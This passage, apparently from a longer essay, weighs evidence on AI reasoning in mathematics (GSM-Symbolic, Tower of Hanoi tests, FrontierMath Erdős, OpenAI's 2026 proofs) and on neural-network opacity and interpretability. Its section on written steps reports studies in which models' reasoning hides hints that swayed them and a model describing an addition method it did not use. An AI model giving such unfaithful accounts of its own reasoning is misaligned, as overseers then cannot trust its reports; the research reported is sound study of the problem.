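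Tao's view of the tools became more favourable in 2026. Nicholson (2026), in *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's forum, reports that Tao called them "ready for primetime" in March because they now saved more time than they wasted. He still regarded them as assistants rather than peers, better at scanning known methods than at deep original ideas. By July he was asking mathematicians to assume that AI would soon handle a reasonable fraction of their tasks, and to think about what they wanted from mathematics. In October, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he argued that solving problems was only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it blindly was harming the field. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, adds that he fears companies use mathematics mainly to test their models. These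 later remarks are mostly about the purpose of mathematics, and a person could agree with all of them and still think that the systems reason well.

"Cleverness" covers several properties that need not go together, so it seems better to test them separately:

- Validity: each step follows from the earlier ones.
- Transfer: the method still works when someone changes a problem in ways that should not matter, or makes it larger.
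- Economy of search: the system finds solutions without an enormous number of failed attempts.
- Knowing when one is wrong: the system withholds or flags the answers that are likely to be mistaken.

Crossing out the sixes fails on the first two. An exhaustive search may reach a perfectly valid result and do terribly on the third.

### Word problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team at Apple, tested transfer in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The resulting 5,000 problems need the same steps as the originals. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One would expect this if the models had partly memorised the originals.

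But this effect was small for the best models. OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at about 95%, and chance alone typically moves such a score by about two points in a sample of 100 questions.

A version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, was much harder for the models. In an example that The Yale Review quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to about 65 percentage points. GPT-4o lost about 32 points and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5.

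Apple's team did not test people on the same problems, and some would surely have subtracted the kiwis too. Pupils learn that word problems rarely contain useless numbers, and a model could pick up the same expectation from its training text. But a reader who asks what the five kiwis have to do with the total will not subtract them, so a fall of 32 points is still evidence of poor transfer. The reasoning model lost about half as much, which suggests that writing out steps reduces the problem but does not remove it.

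The Yale Review says that such failures have not disappeared as systems have improved. It quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out whole solutions, and a simulator checked every move.

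Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely, and near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude could write the 31 correct moves for five disks but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11, perhaps because the Tower of Hanoi is much more common in training text.

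In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles have no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. He also argued that writing out every move for a large tower could exceed the permitted length, and reported that models did well when he asked for a program that would print the moves.

His point about length is correct for the largest towers but does not explain the earlier failures. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 of the small pieces of text called tokens, and some of the models had room for 64,000. A better explanation for at least part of the collapse is that small errors add up. A solution counts only if every move is right, so a constant rate of error produces a steep fall:

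| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A person writing out 1,023 moves would probably make a mistake too. The table does not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles or why the procedure helped so little.

Later experiments partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) found that models easily solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were removed. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time.

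Sampling a model several times and taking the majority answer can reduce the errors in each move. If a model is right 99% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The chance of a perfect solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi then rises from 0.003% to about 74%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used a more elaborate version of this method to solve the puzzle for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers had divided the task into single moves and supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to devise a plan. The result shows that an arrangement of many calls to a model can be reliable where a single long answer is not, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have found that arrangement itself.

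### Problems nobody had solved

Another way to test transfer is to use an open mathematical problem, which has no published solution to copy. But a problem thought to be open may already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found existing papers he had missed.

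By the following summer AI systems had produced real solutions, but the evidence was still hard to judge. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list complaints Tao made in a July lecture. Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and it may be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

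The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark is meant to answer most of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and interesting enough that a person who settled one could publish in a high-level journal. A model has 72 hours and a $300 budget to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access or human help. The checking program compares the formal statement with a trusted copy to stop a model from changing a definition and proving something trivial.

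Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The scores may understate mathematical ability because the models also had to translate their arguments into Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

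In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One of these is Erdős's problem 1, which he posed in 1931 at the age of 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. For n = 4, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

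The repeated attempts also show that Astra's chance of success varied widely between problems. It solved problem 74 in all six tries, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two out of four, and two other problems in one out of three. Epoch AI made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, between two and five at each, and none succeeded. The simple formula for search, which assumes the same success rate for every problem, would therefore be badly wrong here. More tries helped with problems near the limit of Astra's ability but had no visible effect on most of the others.

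After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judge that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. A lookup table would give the same proof each time. Adamczewski and Bloom also caution that a small change in known methods may be enough to solve a famous problem, so a solution need not contain a major new idea.

### OpenAI's October release

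On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the problems fully and another 27% in special cases. Many Erdős problems were among them. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures had solutions as of 29 October.

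About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis implies that none of these zeros has a real part above 1/2. Before October, nobody had proved any fixed upper bound below 1 for the real parts. The new paper claims a bound of 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the Lean library's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

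The papers without a Lean proof deserve less confidence. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Fourteen others needed repairs, though Leech and colleagues say this is normal for advanced mathematics. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

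On 26 October OpenAI claimed three further results, including a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding this proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until other experts can read the proof, it provides little evidence.

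As for economy of search, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person thinks at 150 words a minute, that is two weeks to ten months of full-time work. Mathematicians often spend longer on a difficult problem. The search is extensive, but far shorter than trying random strings would be.

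But the average leaves out the failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so if the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the real cost per success was about eleven times higher. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. Epoch AI's figures, which include failures, are about $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run and $44,000 across all attempts.

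The October results are strong evidence of valid reasoning where Lean has checked them, and good evidence that the reasoning transfers to new problems within mathematics. They do not show that the same model would ignore irrelevant details, such as the five small kiwis, in every word problem. They also come from a field where a program can recognise a correct answer, which is seldom possible in medicine or politics.

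### Knowing when one is wrong

On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra ran out of budget 66 times without submitting a proof that passed. The model had feedback from Lean throughout that its attempts did not work, so its apparent restraint doesn't show that it can recognise its errors without such help, which is a separate ability.

Many tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that a benchmark usually gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and a sensible test-taker would leave the question blank.

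In one sign of progress, an OpenAI model gave no answer to the sixth problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American presented this as a major step, since earlier models would typically have made something up. But one blank answer is weak evidence, and the sign error in the October release shows that a later model could still present an invalid proof as finished. According to Nicholson, Tao was already warning in March 2026 that AI can write polished arguments that hide the weak step.

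### Whether the written steps report the computation

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, though people often read it as a record of how the model got there. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models several worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models tended to choose (A) again, even when it was wrong. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and instead gave plausible arguments for whatever they had chosen.

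A team at Anthropic, led by Yanda Chen, found the same problem in reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

People also explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them. When the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings, most preferred the ones on the right. They said they chose based on the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned position.

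Still, the steps usually serve a purpose. Steps written before the answer become part of the model's input and can affect what comes next, unlike an explanation written afterwards. If a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass, the model needs to write down at least some of the work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that models nearly always showed their working when a hint took several steps to use. So the written steps are probably most reliable as a record of long calculations, and least reliable about small influences that need no calculation, such as a professor's opinion.

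Outsiders cannot check even this much for the October results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to the company calling these compressed accounts "reasoning traces". How the model found a proof doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but without the full record nobody can tell which ideas the model tried first or what led it to the one that worked.

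Even a finished proof may not match the argument that Lean checked. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids, and released a paper along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case Lean has confirmed one but not the one in the paper.

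## Why AI systems are hard to understand

A model's written steps are an unreliable record of how it reached an answer, but anyone who has the weights can also read every number in the network and follow every multiplication. People who do this still usually cannot explain how the network gets its answers, because of the amount there is to read, the way networks encode information, and the way training produces them.

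### What opacity means

Many philosophers start from a definition of opacity that Humphreys (2009) wrote for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. On this definition, a process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know every element of it that is relevant to knowing the result. It is essentially opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all of these elements.

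So whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives the example of a program that estimates loan risk. A bank teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on, while an engineer who wants to improve the program needs to know what happens in between. Zednik also points out that when Humphreys calls a system essentially opaque, he means that fully understanding it is practically impossible, not logically impossible. What a person can find out depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools can make some essentially opaque systems less opaque.

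Size alone can make a process opaque in Humphreys' sense. GPT-3 uses each of its 175 billion weights about once for every word or part of a word it produces. Someone who did one multiplication per second would need more than 5,500 years to work out a single word. Creel adds in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even someone who checked every step might still not see how the steps work together.

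Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data.

People can understand one aspect of a program without understanding the others. Cosmologists knew which model two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Telescopes carried by balloons can record false data even when their software is correct, because cosmic rays flip bits in their memory.

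According to Creel, neural networks lack functional transparency, meaning that people don't know what algorithm a network has learned. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks they also lack structural transparency, because nobody can say how the weights carry out an algorithm that is itself unknown. He grants that networks are fully transparent mathematically, since all the weights can be inspected. The missing understanding is at Marr's middle level, which covers representations and procedures.

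Creel leaves aside secrecy, which is a separate problem. If a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders know even less than the company does, but publishing the weights would not reveal which algorithm they carry out.

How much this ignorance matters depends on what people use a model for. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, compares two uses in cancer research. Biologists who want a model to sort tumours into types can check its classes against clinical and laboratory measurements without looking inside it. To explain how a cancer develops, however, they have to match parts of the model to genes and processes in the cell, which is hard when the model is opaque.

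### Features that share units

In most scientific models, one variable stands for one thing, such as temperature or the number of foxes. Ratti, drawing on Humphreys' later work, contrasts this with the distributed representations in a deep network, where many units (the artificial neurons) together represent one feature of the input, and each unit helps to represent many features. A feature might be that a text is in French, or that a photograph contains a wheel. Mathematicians describe the pattern of activity that corresponds to a feature as a direction.

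Distributed coding also lets a network store more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to draw.

Suppose a network has only two units and needs to record three features. It can give each feature its own pair of activities, pointing in three evenly spaced directions:

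| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activity by the table's number for that unit and feature, then adds the results. If only A is present, the checks give 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. Many networks set negative results to zero, which leaves the right answer here. If A and B are both present, their activities add up to 0.5 in one unit and 0.87 in the other. The checks then give about 0.5 for both A and B, half of what each would give alone.

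This interference does little harm if the features are rare. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 1% of the cases where any appears. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two units on five features. When the features were often present, the networks stored two and ignored the others. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A network with thousands of units has room for vastly more directions that hardly overlap.

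Superposition makes a network hard to read one unit at a time. In the table, an activity of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean B or C. In a large network, a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, so no single label would describe it accurately.

### What training selects for

Training lowers the loss, which depends on the network's outputs and doesn't reward the network for using human concepts. A small calculation shows how little the loss can constrain what happens inside a network. Suppose a program has to compute 2 × colour + size for pieces of fruit, where both properties are numbers. For a fruit with a colour of 3 and a size of 5, the answer is 11.

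One network scores fruit using a unit for colour and a unit for size, with weights of 2 and 1. It gives a fruit with colour 3 and size 5 a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Another network has a unit *u* for colour plus size and a unit *v* for colour minus size, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. For the same fruit, *u* is 8 and *v* is −2, so the score is 1.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2), which is also 11. The two networks give the same score for every fruit, so their losses are identical. A person would understand the first network at a glance, but the loss does not favour it over the second.

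Engineers influence the result, for example by adding a penalty for large weights, but they do not choose the weights. Zednik considers this the cause of the opacity but also a great advantage, because training can produce subtle solutions that people would be unlikely to think of.

Some of what a network has to learn may have no short description. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, although the game can go in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Recognising everyday objects also takes a great many separate facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often carry them. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle.

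Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not easily compress networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. But fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest that people will understand how networks learn much more easily than what the networks have learned.

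### Why the learning is opaque too

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish the difficulty of understanding a finished network from the difficulty of understanding its training. Engineers can record every weight at every step and still not understand why training went quickly, got stuck or suddenly improved. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather.

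One reason AI systems are hard to understand is feedback between weights during training. How each weight changes depends on the current values of the other weights, and its change then affects how they change. A toy network with two weights in a row, whose output is *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *x*, shows this. Suppose the right output for *x* = 1 is 1. If both weights start at exactly 0, changing either one alone has no effect on the output, so gradient descent never moves them. If both start at 0.1, they grow towards 1. If both start at −0.1, they move towards −1 instead, and the trained network gives the same answers with the opposite weights.

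The toy network also illustrates networks' sensitivity to their starting weights. Engineers draw these at random, and Stein and Raidl stress that the recipe for drawing them matters more than the exact values. In one experiment they describe, a network learned its task with one recipe but failed with another that differed in a single setting. In a second experiment, the choice of recipe changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. Engineers have few principles for predicting which recipe will work, so they often have to guess.

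Training is also sensitive to the data and the order in which the network receives them. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which researchers altered one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference. The network trained with the altered image gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning is opaque because of how the process is structured, rather than because people lack access to it or have limited cognitive abilities. Removing the structural properties that cause the opacity would change how networks learn, so some of it may be irreducible. They suspect that looking for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

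The evidence supports the first part of this claim better than the last. It shows that engineers often cannot predict how a training run will go. But a finished network no longer changes, and researchers can study it without having predicted how it would develop. Stein and Raidl also leave open whether explanations of learning carry over from one set of training data to another, since they know of no studies that have tested this.

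### A network that adds with angles

The clearest example of decoding a trained network involves simple arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

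Researchers studied a small network trained to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. A child who can read a clock can learn to do this. The network had only one layer of the kind used in language models and roughly 200,000 weights. The researchers knew its task, its layout and every weight, yet at first nobody could say how it added.

Researchers found that the model turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°, which add up to 420°. Since a full turn is 360°, 420° is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is five hours after nine.

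A network has no angles as such, so it represents each one by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the tip of a clock hand one unit long (measuring angles in the mathematician's way, from the horizontal). It then combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*

For 270° and 150°, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A similar rule gives the sine. To choose an answer, the network in effect scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, while 3 gets 0.87 because it is 30° away, and 8 gets −1 because it is on the opposite side.

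With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only about 3.2° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network separates them more clearly by using five circles, on which adding 1 turns the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 3.2° instead of one step. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

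The researchers tested this explanation by interfering with the network. When they removed one of the five frequencies, the network did much worse. Removing any frequency outside those five did no harm and sometimes helped. This is stronger evidence than showing that a formula gives the same answers as the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes this distinction explicit by calling an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match what happens in the network's layers.

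Decoding the network also explained part of how it learned. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorised those but failed on the rest. Thousands of passes later, it fairly suddenly began to get the rest right. This delayed jump is called grokking, and Stein and Raidl list it among the phenomena that make learning opaque. Nanda and colleagues measured the strength of the five frequencies during training and saw the angle method develop gradually, long before the test scores improved. The scores jumped as a penalty for large weights removed the memorised answers. So researchers can sometimes explain a broad feature of learning without predicting each weight, at least in a network this small.

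*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes other networks that add modulo a number by averaging the positions of the two hands instead of adding their angles. The direction halfway between 270° and 150° is 210°, which is half of their sum, 420°, so it also identifies the sum. This method gives a weak signal when the hands point in nearly opposite directions, which helped the researchers distinguish these networks from the ones that add angles. Fairly small changes to a network's design determined which method it learned.

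### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Nobody designed Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, specifically to add. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced what happens inside the model when it completes "36+59=" and found two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates that the sum is around 92. The other works out only the last digit, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which always gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

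The features for the last digit were also active in text with no obvious connection to sums, such as a list of references, where the model could work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This method is taught in school and is common in the model's training text, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. Its explanation gives the right result but is not faithful to how the model did the sum. A model learns to add by predicting the answers to sums and learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, so its explanation need not match its method.

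### How much researchers can decode

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find features that share units. This second network is trained to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of directions, using as few of them as possible. In the table above, the activity −0.5 and 0.87 could mean B alone at strength 1. It could also mean A and C at strength 1 and B at strength 2, because A, B and C cancel out at equal strengths. Training penalises the total strength used, which is 1 for the first reading and 4 for the second, so the autoencoder uses B alone.

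In 2024 another Anthropic team applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers increased that feature's activity, the model described itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does. But extracting more features often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so it is unclear whether the features are the network's own units of thought or partly a product of the method.

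In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and they gave work on them a lower priority. Lindsey and colleagues said their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

Another option is to train networks that are easier to understand from the start. In November 2025 OpenAI described small language models that it had trained while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Its researchers could then isolate tiny circuits, such as one that closes quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These models were much less capable than the ones people use.

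By late 2026 researchers could explain some small networks almost completely and particular behaviours of larger ones in part, but no one had published a full account of the procedures in a large language model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the hope of reaching one as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Lillicrap and Kording's balloons give a reason to doubt it, because much of what a language model has learned may have no short rule like the one for addition.

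### Whether people already understand these networks

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the premise that networks are mysterious. They argue that we know how networks work because people designed and built them, know what they are for, and know which mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. In their view, nobody can predict everything a network will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases, which nobody calls incomprehensible. They consider claims to the contrary inappropriate at best and malicious at worst, because such claims use mystery to sell AI.

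The claim that "nobody understands AI" is far too sweeping. Engineers understand the arithmetic, the training code and the task, which is enough to build networks that work. Failing to predict what a system will do is also weak evidence that we don't understand it. A physicist can understand a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, without being able to predict where it will be in a minute.

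But everything on their list was already known about the network that added modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues still had to discover that it used angles, and this increased their understanding in any ordinary sense of the word. They had been missing the network's method, which is a level of description between the task and the arithmetic. The comparison with pendulums leaves out the method, because a pendulum does not solve a problem by one of several possible methods.

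Knowing the parts of a system often doesn't explain its larger patterns. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Someone would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in its data. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a few quantities like temperature could summarise a brain, because each brain cell, unlike the interchangeable atoms of a gas, may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The connections in a trained network are not interchangeable either, so the same doubt may apply to the network.

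The dispute is partly about the word "understand", which doesn't have to mean knowing the middle level. But knowing that level is useful in practical ways that knowing the other two is not. A child who adds 36 and 59 by the school method and forgets to carry will answer 85. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could instead answer 105 if its estimate were too high. Someone who knows only that the system was trained to add has no reason to check for that mistake.

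## Whether opacity is a sign of superior intelligence

When an AI system beats every expert and nobody can say how, it is tempting to conclude that its thinking has gone beyond ours. In steps, the argument is:

1. The system gets better results than we do.
2. We cannot follow how it gets them.
3. Therefore it thinks in ways that are beyond us.

The first premise supports the performance claim without any help. What the second adds depends on how often people would fail to follow a system whose thinking was *not* beyond them. By the rule that applied to the student with the phone, learning that a system is opaque multiplies the odds that its thinking exceeds ours by:

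P(opaque if beyond us) / P(opaque if not beyond us)

For a large neural network, both probabilities are close to 1. If they were 0.99 and 0.95, the factor would be 1.04, which is almost no evidence. The network that added modulo 113 was also opaque until researchers decoded it, even though its task was simple arithmetic.

### A proof too long to read

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives a computer proof that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

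The number of ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups has 2,356 digits, so no program could try them all. Instead, the program places a few numbers and works out what follows. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, 5 has to go in the second. If 12 is also in the second group, 13 has to go in the first, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When a chain like this forces a whole triple into one group, the program can rule out every division that includes the original choices.

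The researchers first shrank the problem by ignoring any triple with a number that occurs in no other triple, since that number can always go in whichever group breaks the triple up. Repeating this step reduced the numbers to keep track of from 6,494 to 3,745. One program then split the problem into a million cases and split those again into billions, and a second program solved the resulting cases. The work took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 1,000 characters a minute without a break would need about 380,000 years to read it.

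The program settled a question that mathematicians had left open for decades, and nobody can follow the whole proof, so both premises of the argument are true. But a patient schoolchild could check most of the individual steps. There are just far too many of them, so it would be odd to say that the program thinks in ways beyond us. Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information". They also supplied much of the ingenuity themselves, cutting the estimated computing time from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000 by adjusting the rules for splitting the problem.

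People can understand the last step of the proof. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 fits in neither group. The reason those four numbers must be placed this way is somewhere in the 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a proof that people could read exists. If none exists, the difficulty comes from the theorem, and even a far more intelligent prover would have to produce an unreadable proof.

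A machine can outperform people without being opaque. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone, and engineers can explain everything it does. Endgame tablebases also outperform people using a simple method, although their moves can look mysterious.

### Why a better player is hard to predict

The best case for the argument starts with an idea from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much smarter character would think of without being that smart.

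Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you could predict what Deep Blue would play in any chess position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all its moves.

This reasoning seems right within the principle's own limits. The principle does not apply to noughts and crosses, where a person can learn perfect play and no machine can do better. It also rules out help from a machine. One reader of the entry objects that anyone could carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper and get the exact move. That is true in theory, but it would take far too long to be useful in a game.

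The larger problem is that under Vinge's Principle, superior intelligence implies unpredictability, but the argument from opacity needs the reverse inference. Arbital describes a counterexample. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks a move at random according to your probabilities. You are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

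Surprise by itself is not evidence of intelligence. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than you saw, but if RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, does the same, it has probably blundered. You can tell which is more likely only because you know how each player chooses its moves or how its earlier games ended.

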